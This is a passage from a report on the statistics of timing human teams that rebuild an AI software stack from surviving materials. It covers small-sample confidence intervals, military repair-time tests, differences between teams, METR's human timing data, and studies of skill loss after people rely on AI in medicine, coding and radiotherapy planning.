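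*S*(*t*) = the product of (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ) over all finishing times up to *t*,

where *n*ᵢ is the number of teams still working just before a finishing time and *d*ᵢ is the number that finish then.

| Hour | Teams still working just before | What happens | Calculation | Share still working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6 | One finishes | 1 × 5/6 | 83% |
| 100 | 5 | One finishes | 5/6 × 4/5 | 67% |
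| 120 | 4 | One finishes | 4/6 × 3/4 | 50% |
| 160 | 3 | One finishes | 3/6 × 2/3 | 33% |
| 400 | 2 | One finishes | 2/6 × 1/2 | 17% |
| 500 | 1 | The evaluator ends the attempt | No change | 17% |

The area under this curve up to hour 500 is the mean of 227 hours calculated above. The curve never falls below 17 per cent, so the evaluator cannot use these attempts to estimate the time by which 90 per cent of teams would finish. The evaluator can report only that this time appears to be more than 500 hours.

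Because the only unfinished attempt comes at the end, the method gives the same shares as simple counting. It becomes useful when an attempt ends early. Suppose the sixth team had stopped at hour 130 because its engineers had to deal with an unrelated emergency. The calculation doesn't change up to hour 120, when half the teams are still working. At hour 160, only two teams remain and one of them finishes, so the share still working falls to 1/2 × 1/2 = 25 per cent. The method therefore estimates that 75 per cent of teams would finish within 168 hours. Ignoring the interrupted team would give four out of five, or 80 per cent, and treating it as a failure would give four out of six, or 67 per cent.

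This works only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to how the rebuild was going. If managers withdrew the engineers because the attempt looked hopeless, the team was probably slower than the others, and 75 per cent would be too optimistic. An evaluator should therefore record why each attempt ended and not let anyone end one for lack of progress before the time limit.

A lognormal curve also allows for unfinished attempts, but it can give quite different answers. The curve that best fits all six original times, with the last entered as "more than 500", has a median of about 189 hours and implies that only 44 per cent of teams would finish within 168 hours, although four of the six did. The two slow attempts stretch the whole curve because a lognormal distribution does not separately model teams that get stuck. Six observations are too few to show whether the curve or the simple count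 is closer to the truth, so starting with the count is safer.

### Comparing the six attempts with the 168-hour objective

Four of the six teams met the 168-hour rebuild objective, which is the time left for human work after retraining and testing. The observed success rate is 67 per cent, but with only six teams, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 96 per cent.

The interval, from 22 to 96 per cent, contains the true success rates that are compatible with four successes in six attempts. If only 22 per cent of all possible teams could meet the objective, a sample of six would contain four or more successes just 2.5 per cent of the time. If 96 per cent could meet it, a sample of six would contain four or fewer successes about 2.5 per cent of the time. The owner therefore cannot tell from these attempts whether teams would usually miss the objective or almost always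 meet it.

The uncertainty about the median is just as large. Each team has an even chance of being faster or slower than the true median, so the chance that all six fall on the same side of it is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 per cent. The range from the fastest to the slowest of the six times is therefore a 97 per cent confidence interval for the true median. Here it runs from 80 hours to an unknown figure above 500.

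Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that the teams resemble those that would be available after a real loss. Six attempts by overlapping groups of engineers would provide less information than six by separate teams. Some of the spread in rebuild times may come from differences in skill between the teams, not from the difficulty of the stack.

### How the military tests a repair time

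The US armed forces have had to make similar decisions about equipment, with the advantage that a repair may take half an hour. *MIL-HDBK-470A*, a Department of Defense handbook from 1997, sets out 11 test methods, which the British manual reprints. Most are hypothesis tests, in which engineers choose between two statements about the equipment and limit the chance of choosing wrongly.

The Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems gives an example of a test of mean repair time. The null hypothesis is that the mean is 30 minutes, which the buyer wants. The alternative is 60 minutes, which the buyer would refuse. The test has a 10 per cent chance of failing good equipment, called the producer's risk, and a 10 per cent chance of passing bad equipment, called the consumer's risk. According to the manual, the consumer's risk is the more serious one in most engineering situations, because a failed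 test leads to delay and redesign, but a wrongly passed one leaves the buyer with higher support costs for as long as the equipment is in service.

The handbook's own example is stricter, with means of 30 and 45 minutes and both risks at 5 per cent. If repair times are lognormal, the number of repairs to time is

*n* = (*z*₁*μ*₀ + *z*₂*μ*₁)² × (e^(*σ*²) − 1)/(*μ*₁ − *μ*₀)²,

where *μ*₀ and *μ*₁ are the two means, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ depend on the two risks. A risk of 5 per cent gives a *z* of 1.65. With *σ*² estimated at 0.6 from earlier experience, the result is 56 repairs. A version without the lognormal assumption needs 43, but engineers must already know how widely the times vary.

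If the 56 repairs vary as much as expected, the equipment passes with a measured mean of up to about 36 minutes, rather than 30, to allow for bad luck in the sample. Equipment with a true mean of 40 minutes would still have a 21 per cent chance of passing. Anyone who reports that a repair time or a rebuild time "passed" should therefore state the two risks.

The formula depends on the ratio of the two means, so distinguishing a mean rebuild time of 168 hours from one of 336 takes as many attempts as distinguishing 30 minutes from 60. With risks of 10 per cent and the same *σ*², it gives only 13 attempts. However, the handbook requires at least 30 for this test, because the means of skewed times follow a bell curve only in fairly large samples. Other methods in the handbook need 20, 30 or 50 repairs. An organisation might time that many circuit board replacements in a week, but it would struggle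 to run 30 rebuilds in a decade.

### Counting the attempts that run over

In one of the handbook's methods, engineers only count how many repairs exceed a fixed time limit, so they need no assumption about how repair times are distributed. In the handbook's example, the equipment is acceptable if half of all repairs take longer than 30 minutes and unacceptable if three quarters do. To keep the risks of failing acceptable equipment and passing unacceptable equipment at 10 per cent each, engineers time 23 repairs and pass the equipment if no more than 14 take longer than 30 minutes.

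Counting the attempts that miss the objective works well for rebuilds. A team that has worked for 500 hours without finishing has missed a 168-hour objective, so the evaluator can count its attempt without estimating when it would have finished. Only an attempt that was stopped before hour 168 for an outside reason remains unclassified. However, the handbook's thresholds are too lenient for most owners, because equipment can pass when 61 per cent of the repairs exceed the limit.

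Another method is sequential testing, in which engineers check the results after each repair and stop as soon as the outcome is clear. To show that 90 per cent of repairs meet a time limit, they can accept the equipment after 26 repairs if none has exceeded the limit, or after 46 if one has. They reject it if two of the first 13 exceed the limit. The six invented attempts include two misses, so they would fail this test. Sequential testing could save an organisation a lot of money when a stack is clearly too hard to rebuild, but it saves much less when people can rebuild it reliably.

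### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose instead that every team meets the objective. If the true success rate were *R*, the chance that *n* independent teams would all succeed is *R*ⁿ. To show a rate of at least *R* with confidence *C*, an evaluator needs enough successes to make that chance no greater than 1 − *C*:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*)/ln *R*.

An evaluator needs 29 successes in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 90 per cent of teams would succeed. If one team fails, the evaluator needs 46 attempts in total. Eight successes in a row are enough to show, with 80 per cent confidence, that at least 80 per cent of teams would succeed.

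| Attempts, all successful | Success rate shown with 95% confidence | Success rate shown with 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 37% | 58% |
| 6 | 61% | 76% |
| 8 | 69% | 82% |
| 29 | 90% | 95% |

Twenty-nine teams of four would need 116 engineers, before allowing for night shifts. If each team took 120 hours with all four people on duty, they would work 13,920 person-hours in total, about seven years of one person's working time. The trial would also need enough chip time to train the model 29 times. Very few organisations could do this, and those with 116 suitable engineers probably have less reason to worry about their ability to rebuild.

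Showing that teams cannot reliably meet the objective takes fewer attempts than showing that they can. If 90 per cent of teams could meet it, the chance that the first two would both miss it would be 1 per cent. An owner who claimed 90 per cent reliability would therefore have to explain two initial failures, but two initial successes would do little to support the claim.

### Choosing a pass rule

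An organisation that wants a simple verdict from six attempts needs to decide beforehand how many must succeed. The choice depends on which mistake would cost more. These are the chances that an organisation passes under three possible rules:

| True success rate | At least four of six | At least five of six | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34% | 11% | 2% |
| 80% | 90% | 66% | 26% |
| 90% | 98% | 89% | 53% |

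The first rule would pass a third of the organisations whose teams succeed only half the time. The third rule would almost never pass them, but it would also fail nearly half of those with a true success rate of 90 per cent. Requiring five of six is a reasonable compromise for an internal target. An owner who depends on human rebuilding as the last safeguard might insist on all six and accept that a false alarm would mean further training and another round of attempts.

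The invented organisation passes under the first rule and fails under the other two, so someone has to choose the rule before seeing the times. No rule should use the mean, because a single stuck team can decide the result and a manager can change it by ending an attempt early.

### What to report from a few attempts

With six attempts or fewer, the evaluator should publish the time for each one. A list such as "80, 100, 120, 160, 400 and more than 500 hours of human work" takes little more room than a mean and lets readers calculate any summary they prefer. The evaluator should also report how many teams met the objective, with a confidence interval for the proportion. In the invented example, four of six teams met it, and the interval is 22 to 96 per cent. If the owner wants one typical figure, the median is the best choice, reported as a range alongside the slowest time. A mean is acceptable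 for a budget if it includes the unfinished attempts and the evaluator states the time limit.

An organisation that can make only one attempt should treat it as a demonstration. A success shows that people can rebuild that version of the stack from those materials, which is enough to set the rebuild point, but it is almost no evidence of how often other teams would succeed. If the attempt fails, the organisation knows that this team could not do it in time, and the record of where the team got stuck may be more useful than the time itself. The component times are also useful, because one attempt at the whole stack produces six of them.

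Unless the owner needs only a verdict, stopping every attempt at the objective to pay for more teams gains too little precision to justify losing the late rebuild times. In the invented example, the two slow teams worked a combined 564 hours after missing the 168-hour objective. The money spent on those hours would have paid for three more attempts of up to 168 hours each. If two of the three had succeeded, the result would have been six of nine, with an interval of about 30 to 93 per cent instead of 22 to 96.

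## Separating differences between teams from the difficulty of the system

Two of the six invented teams worked for at least 400 hours on a rebuild that the other four finished within 160. All six had the same stack, so its difficulty cannot explain the gap, and the slow teams must have been less able or less lucky. An organisation that made only one attempt, with a slow team, would have no comparison and might wrongly conclude that hardly anyone could rebuild its stack.

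Suppose a single attempt takes 240 hours of human work, twice the 120 hours the planner expected. The stack may be twice as hard to rebuild as expected, the team may be half as fast as most, or one bad decision in the first week may have added 120 hours. All three causes could also have contributed, each adding about 26 per cent, since 1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 ≈ 2. Any three factors that multiply to 2 fit the result equally well.

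### How much programmers differ on the same task

The most famous measurement of differences between programmers is a ratio of 28 to 1. It comes from a 1966 experiment in which Grant and Sackman timed 12 professionals debugging programs. On one program, the slowest took 170 hours and the fastest took six. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, reanalyzed the raw data and found that the ratio mixed two working conditions. Half the programmers had used an interactive terminal, while the others had waited two hours for the result of each run. Within either group, the largest ratio was 14 to 1. Three people had also chosen to write in assembly language, which takes much longer than the recommended language, and two of them had the longest times. Without these three, the ratio falls to 9.5 to 1.

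Even a correct ratio of slowest to fastest is a poor measure, because it tends to grow with the number of people tested. Prechelt instead divides each group into a slower and a faster half and compares their medians. He collected 1,491 timings of 614 people from 61 experiments or parts of experiments. The slower half typically took about twice as long as the faster, with larger differences for writing programs than for understanding or modifying them. He also cites an earlier field study by DeMarco and Lister, which found a ratio of 1.9 among 166 professional developers from 35 organisations.

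*Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) gives a similar example from a later experiment by Prechelt. Programmers who used Java took between 3.8 and 63 hours, a ratio of about 17, but the time at the 75th percentile was only 2.55 times that at the 25th.

These ratios can be converted into a standard deviation of log time, the *σ* of a lognormal distribution. If *q* is the ratio of the 75th percentile to the 25th, then

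*σ* = ln *q* / 1.35.

Ratios of 1.9, 2 and 2.55 give standard deviations of about 0.48, 0.51 and 0.69. The invented example below uses 0.6 for the differences between teams.

Rebuild teams might differ by more or less than this. The studies timed individuals. In a team, one person's strengths may make up for another's weaknesses, but one slow engineer on the critical path can delay everybody. Prechelt found no sign that longer tasks produced wider differences, but his tasks took hours, not weeks. He also warns that in most of the experiments some people finished sooner by handing in worse work. If the rebuilt stack has to pass a demanding acceptance test, a team cannot save time this way, and teams that do worse work would take longer to pass.

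### METR's timings of skilled people

METR, which tests AI systems, has more recent data on how long people take to complete software tasks. It uses these times to describe the length of the tasks an AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* used 97 tasks from a collection called HCAST. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made about 460 attempts, of which 286 were counted as successful. Researchers had to estimate the time for 21 tasks, and the others averaged about four successes each.

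METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. In a January post on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says the ordinary mean is about 25 per cent higher. It also explains that it leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Some got bored or lacked the right expertise, and the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. But leaving out the failures makes tasks look shorter, especially the long ones, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

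METR (2026) measured how much people's times vary in a March analysis. About 80 per cent of single successful attempts were within a factor of three of the task's estimated true length. METR models this variation as lognormal, with a standard deviation of 0.78 in log time. For the average of *n* attempts, the standard deviation is 0.78/√*n*, or 0.39 for four attempts. The 0.78 combines differences in skill with luck, so it does not measure how much the same person's time would change on another day.

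Estimates were less accurate than attempts. The range needed to cover 80 per cent of researchers' estimates extended a factor of four in either direction. If planners are no better at estimating, the 120 hours expected for the single invented attempt could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and an error of that size would explain the whole delay.

*Think Fast* (2026) assumes much less uncertainty. It reuses some of METR's task times and sets bounds at 0.7 and 1.5 times each published figure, because METR publishes none. By METR's measure of variation, a task would need about seven successful attempts for these bounds to contain its true length 80 per cent of the time.

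More timings would help, but long ones are expensive. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had measured human times for only five. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for relying on a very small, biased sample of its own peers. Teams drawn from one company's engineers and their acquaintances would be open to the same criticism.

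In METR's most relevant result for rebuilds, contractors worked on real problems in METR's own code that its maintainers had also solved. On the four problems with times for both, the contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The contractors often did not know the code's tools. Four problems are too few for a reliable ratio, but the difference is far larger than the usual twofold gap between faster and slower programmers. Knowing the particular system may therefore matter more than general skill.

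### A model of teams and components

Maintenance engineers faced a similar mixture of causes in the 1960s. RCA Service Company's *Maintainability Engineering* (1963), a study for the US Air Force, attributes repair time to the equipment's design, the personnel, and their support, such as tools and manuals. The three affect one another, since a complicated design needs technicians with more skill. In 101 timed tasks on three types of equipment, contingencies, which contributed nothing to the repair, took more time than any other category.

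For a rebuild, the surviving materials play the part of support, and the evaluator can give every team the same ones. That leaves the team, the component and chance. A standard statistical model separates them:

ln *t*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ.

Here *t*ᵢⱼ is the time team *i* takes to rebuild component *j*. The overall level, *μ*, is the average log time across all teams and components. The team effect, *a*ᵢ, is positive for slow teams and negative for fast ones, and the component effect, *b*ⱼ, is positive for hard components and negative for easy ones. Each set of effects averages zero. The remainder, *e*ᵢⱼ, includes luck and any particular strength or weakness team *i* has with component *j*.

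Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying times. In the invented example, the data pipeline, trainer and inference server typically take 40, 90 and 60 hours. Their geometric mean is 60 hours, so the trainer takes 1.5 times the overall level. A team with an effect of 0.6 takes e^0.6 = 1.82 times as long as a typical team, so the model predicts

60 × 1.5 × 1.82 = 164 hours

for its trainer. If the team actually takes 180 hours, the remainder accounts for the other 10 per cent.

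### Rotating teams between components

An evaluator can fit this model only if each team rebuilds several components and several teams rebuild each component. If one team rebuilds only the trainer, another rebuilds only the server, and the trainer takes longer, the evaluator can't tell whether the trainer is harder or its team is slower. A single team that rebuilds everything can show which components it finds hardest, but not whether it is slow at all of them. The teams must also be linked by shared components. If three teams rebuild only the pipeline and trainer while three others rebuild only the server and deployment, the evaluator can't separate team speed from component difficulty when comparing the two groups.

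This rotation for six teams meets the conditions:

| Team | Rebuilds first | Rebuilds second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data pipeline | Trainer |
| 2 | Trainer | Inference server |
| 3 | Inference server | Data pipeline |
| 4 | Trainer | Data pipeline |
| 5 | Inference server | Trainer |
| 6 | Data pipeline | Inference server |

Four teams rebuild each component, two as their first task and two as their second. This balance matters because a team may work faster on its second component after learning how the stack is organised, or slower because it is tired.

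The first three teams are enough to show how the method works. In the invented example, suppose that team 1 takes twice as long as a typical team, team 2 is typical, team 3 takes half as long, and luck plays no part:

| Team | Data pipeline | Trainer | Inference server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 hours | 180 hours | – |
| 2 | – | 90 hours | 60 hours |
| 3 | 20 hours | – | 30 hours |
| Average | 50 hours | 135 hours | 45 hours |

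Team 2 rebuilt both the trainer and the server, and took 1.5 times as long over the trainer. The averages give a ratio of 3 because the slowest team worked on the trainer and the fastest on the server. Teams 1 and 3 both rebuilt the data pipeline, so their times can be used to check team 2's ratio. Team 1 took 2.25 times as long over the trainer as over the pipeline, and team 3 took two thirds as long over the pipeline as over the server, which also gives 2.25 × 2/3 = 1.5. A team's speed cancels out when the evaluator compares two of that team's times. With real data, the two estimates would differ slightly, and the evaluator would use the model to find the ratio that best fits both.

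Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues warn in *Mastering Variation in Human Studies* that averaging over tasks or participants can hide differences and lead to false conclusions. They recommend examining results at several levels, from single tasks and people up to overall averages.

The full rotation produces 12 times, from which the evaluator estimates one overall level, five independent team effects and two independent component effects. That leaves four pieces of information for measuring the remainder. If the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.3, the evaluator can estimate with 95 per cent confidence the ratio of two components' difficulties to within a factor of about 1.6. If 12 separate teams each rebuilt one component instead, the factor would be about 2.5.

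At the reference hours, the rotation takes 4 × (40 + 90 + 60) = 760 hours of component work, compared with 6 × 270 = 1,620 hours for six whole rebuilds. Whole rebuilds would also let an evaluator fit the model, because every team works on every component. They would test integration too, which the rotation leaves out. But in a whole rebuild, different sub-teams would work on different components, so one "team effect" would have to describe several groups of people. If each team's best engineer worked on the trainer, the trainer would look easier than it is.

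The remaining variation is harder to divide between luck and a team's special weakness with one component. The evaluator would need the same team to rebuild the same component twice, but people remember how they did it the first time.

### What six teams can show about the typical time

Rotation improves comparisons between components, but the estimated typical time for the whole stack still depends on which six teams took part. With a standard deviation of 0.6 in log time, a team one standard deviation slower than typical takes 1.8 times as long, and about 95 per cent of teams fall within a factor of 3.2 of the typical time.

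The average log time of six teams has a standard error of 0.6/√6 = 0.245. If the evaluator had to estimate the standard deviation from the same six teams, the 95 per cent interval would use the *t* distribution, which allows for that extra uncertainty:

2.571 × 0.245 = 0.63, and e^0.63 ≈ 1.9.

The typical time is therefore known only to within a factor of about 1.9 either way. If the six times had a geometric mean of 120 hours, the interval would run from 64 to 225 hours, which extends well below and well above the 168-hour objective. The simpler normal approximation replaces 2.571 with 1.96 and gives a factor of 1.6, but it is suitable only if the standard deviation is known from many earlier teams.

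| Teams | Factor either way, *t* interval | Factor either way, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

These figures include only the differences between teams, and luck would widen them. RCA Service Company found similar variation in ordinary repairs, whose times had a standard deviation 1.07 times the mean. It calculated that 50 repairs would be enough to estimate the mean to within 25 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence. For a radar with over 10,000 electronic parts, it chose 50 possible failures in proportion to how often each type of part failed, so 41 of them were vacuum tube failures. An organisation cannot sample 50 rebuilds, so it has to reduce the differences between teams or measure them.

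### Four ways to allow for the team

| Remedy | Cost in the invented example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration task | 192 person-hours, for six teams of four working eight hours each | It may not predict rebuild times |
| Adjustment for experience and team size | A short questionnaire | Six teams are too few to estimate the adjustment |
| Fixed roles | Finding people to fill each role | The real team may lack one of the roles |
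| Same teams in each round | Keeping those people available | They remember the last rebuild |

A calibration task is a short piece of work that every team does before the rebuild. If the logarithm of the time teams take on it has a correlation of *r* with the logarithm of their rebuild time, adjusting for it reduces the standard deviation between teams from 0.6 to 0.6√(1 − *r*²). With *r* = 0.7, the standard deviation falls to 0.43, and the uncertainty for six teams, by the normal approximation, falls from a factor of 1.6 to 1.4. This is as good as doubling the number of teams, and it takes less than half the 480 person-hours of one rebuild attempt. With *r* = 0.3, the improvement is negligible. Nobody appears to have measured this correlation for rebuilds.

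The evaluator would also need results from many other teams on the same short task. Without them, the task would show which of the six teams were faster, but not whether all six were slower than usual. The task should last several hours, because instructions and submission can take up much of a shorter one. When METR's researchers reviewed 50 recordings for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they found that people spent 25 to 75 per cent of a 5-to-15-minute task reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

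Adjusting for years of experience takes less work, but the evidence for it is weak. According to Cantara's wiki page *productivity factor is 5-10 fold among developers*, Sackman and colleagues found no relationship between programmers' experience and their productivity. The page only briefly describes an old, small study, so it doesn't prove that experience is irrelevant, but an evaluator should not assume that a team with ten years' experience is twice as fast as one with five. Six teams are also too few to estimate the relationship, because fitting an overall level, an effect of experience and an effect of team size would leave only three degrees of freedom for estimating the error. Giving every team the same number of people is safer than correcting for size afterwards.

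Fixed roles remove another avoidable difference between teams. Each team could have one engineer each for data, training, serving and integration, so that no team loses a week because none of its members has trained a model. As in the military repair trials, the participants should resemble the people who would do the job in practice. If the organisation employs only one engineer who understands training, results from six teams that each include a training specialist would be falsely reassuring.

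Keeping the same teams helps most when the evaluator wants to compare rounds. If six new teams took part each time, differences between the teams alone could make two rounds differ by a factor of about two, even by the normal approximation. With the same teams, each team's effect cancels out, but the teams also get faster with practice. An organisation could keep three teams and replace three, using the returning teams to compare rounds and the new ones to see how teams perform without practice.

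Fixing team sizes and roles costs so little that most organisations should start there. Rotation is the best use of a moderate budget when the owner wants to know which components are hardest to rebuild. A calibration task is worth adding once enough outside teams have done it.

### Reporting the team's time and the adjusted difficulty

The owner of a stack may see no point in adjusting recovery times for differences between teams, because after a real loss the organisation has to rely on the engineers it has. An adjustment could even hide a serious problem. If a slow team takes 219 hours and the evaluator reports only that a typical team would have taken 120, the owner may think the organisation can meet its 168-hour objective.

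The owner is right that only the actual time should decide whether the organisation met its objective, but that time does not show what to improve. Suppose two organisations each record 219 hours and miss the objective. The first has a team that takes 1.82 times as long as a typical team, so its stack's adjusted difficulty is 219/1.82 = 120 hours. The second has a typical team, so its stack's adjusted difficulty is 219 hours. The first should train its engineers or hire others, while the second should simplify its stack or document it better. Better training might help the second a little, but a typical team would still miss the objective with that stack.

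An evaluator should therefore report both the actual time and the adjusted difficulty, with the actual time first because it is much more certain. For example, a single team might take 219 hours on a system with an adjusted difficulty of 120 hours. If the adjustment relied on a calibration task with a correlation of 0.7, the 95 per cent interval for the adjusted difficulty would be about 52 to 278 hours, even if luck had no effect.

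The report also has to specify what kind of team counts as typical. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its human times probably overstate how long an expert would take, because the people it timed knew less about each task than professionals doing similar work in their own jobs. A rebuild could be several times as difficult for outside engineers as for the staff who maintain the stack.

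The gap between insiders and outsiders is worth measuring in itself. An organisation could give the same surviving materials to its own engineers and to an outside team, after both had done a calibration task on an unrelated system. If the two teams were equally fast on the calibration task but the insiders rebuilt the stack in 120 hours and the outsiders in 600, much of the knowledge needed for the rebuild would probably be in the insiders' heads but not in the documents. The organisation would then meet its recovery time objective only while those engineers stayed.

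## What happens to human performance when AI help is removed

A team may take longer to rebuild an AI system even if its members stay the same, because engineers who once wrote a trainer by hand may forget how after AI has done it for several years. Engineers who join later may never learn, and would have to start from the beginning where the others might need only a refresher. The best evidence would be timings of people rebuilding the same stack before and after AI took over much of the work. The research described here covers other tasks, mainly in medicine and education, and mostly measures accuracy or test scores instead of time.

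### Colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI marked suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

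The comparison covers only unaided examinations, in roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before AI (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

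With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which was better than their unaided rate in the same months but no better than their unaided rate before they had AI. An organisation that first timed its engineers without AI after years of using it could miss a similar decline, because its baseline would already include any loss.

Several things other than lost skill could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the records do not include how long each search took. The two clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could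 be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation. Its search found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off. Even if AI caused the fall in performance, then, they may not have forgotten anything. A rebuild team might recover from a lapse in attention within a day, especially since a failed test would alert it to mistakes, but relearning how to write a trainer would take much longer.

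### A Norwegian follow-up

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. The researchers analysed 5,013 colonoscopies and counted those in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. They classed doctors who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies as experienced.

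| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. Six of the doctors did worse after losing the AI than before they had it, five did better and two stayed about the same.

In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors were still using AI on other days, while in the Norwegian one they had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. A rebuild would at first resemble the Polish study, because people would have relied on AI until the day they lost it. If it lasted months, it would become more like the Norwegian one.

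The Norwegian result does not rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall in detection rate from 28.3 to roughly 23 per cent, almost as large as the Polish one. AI had not improved these doctors' detection rate, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The inexperienced group also had about 17 months' more practice by then, which could have hidden a loss.

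Pedersen and colleagues raise the same objection to a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection rates did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it "a reassuring signal". The result is reassuring about the doctors' performance, but three years of ordinary experience could have offset some harm from AI.

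### Learning a skill with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers at Anthropic, ran a trial in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task using an unfamiliar code library. Everyone could search the web and read instructions, and a randomly chosen half could also use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors, which is much of the work in a rebuild.

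The AI group did not save a significant amount of time, according to the comparison of such trials in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). Shen and Tamkin also studied screen recordings to see how people used the assistant. Those who stayed engaged with the problem tended to learn as much as people without AI, while those who delegated the work learned less. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so the engaged ones might have learned more anyway.

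The engineers had never used the library before, so the trial is evidence about acquiring a skill, not losing one. It also covers a single short task, whereas an engineer who works on the same stack for years has many more chances to learn.

In a school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower on an unaided exam after four 90-minute sessions. A version that gave hints instead of answers eliminated the decline (Park, Kim and Han, *The enrichment paradox*, 2026). *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a similar pattern in trials with 1,222 participants. People who had used AI did about 0.42 standard deviations worse once they had to work without it, and the harm was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

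Other studies found that AI helped people learn. In a supervised trial with 211 participants, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mainly asked for explanations, while those who had asked the assistant to write text for them lost their gains when it was removed. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, also report that doctors who trained with AI performed better colonoscopies later, but the study had only six doctors, too few to separate the effect of the training from differences between people.

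How people use AI therefore seems to matter more than whether they have it. If AI writes 80 per cent of the code at two companies, but staff at one ask why a change works while staff at the other only approve it, the two could end up with engineers of very different skill. So the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how well people could rebuild the stack.

### Accounts from people at work

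The closest account to a timed rebuild comes from cancer treatment, where specialists called dosimetrists plan how much radiation each part of the body should receive. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of a North American hospital system that had introduced AI for this work. The study included 52 observed planning sessions, 24 interviews and five workshops, with 42 participants in all. Planning became 15 per cent faster with AI. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand.

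Ehsan and colleagues asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan from scratch without AI. Both finished but took longer than they used to, though the paper doesn't report either time and describes the exercise as informal. The case may have been harder than usual, or the dosimetrists may have worked more slowly in a workshop than at their own desks. The exercise also had no comparison group of dosimetrists who had continued to plan by hand.

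The observations suggest how a skill might fade. One dosimetrist used to make three or four plans by hand for each patient, but often stopped after one or two once she had seen the AI's plan. To try to prevent this, one staff member made at least one plan a week without AI, and another ran a weekly bet on who could predict the AI's output. Nobody measured whether either practice preserved their skills.

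A longer period of automation had a clearer effect on a group of accountants. Scientific American describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team in which accountants had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The case is closer to a rebuild than most of the medical evidence because the accountants had to do the whole job themselves again, but it doesn't show how quickly they relearned it.

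Engineers who run AI systems have similar worries. Alex Palcuie, whose job at Anthropic is to keep Claude running, says in his QCon London talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that since about January 2026 he has consulted Claude before his monitoring dashboards. Claude had impressed him on New Year's Eve, when he asked it about a burst of server errors. It found that some 200 accounts were each sending exactly 22 images, and linked them to a batch of about 4,000 recently created accounts that looked fraudulent. On his own, Palcuie would have treated the errors as an ordinary bug.

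Palcuie trusts Claude less to identify causes. Claude's servers keep a cache of intermediate results to avoid processing the same text repeatedly. When the cache fails, the servers must redo that work, and the number of requests on Palcuie's graphs roughly doubles just as the errors appear. Claude usually concludes that demand has risen and the company needs more servers. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times. He recognises the fault because he has seen it so often, but he expects a new colleague would believe Claude.

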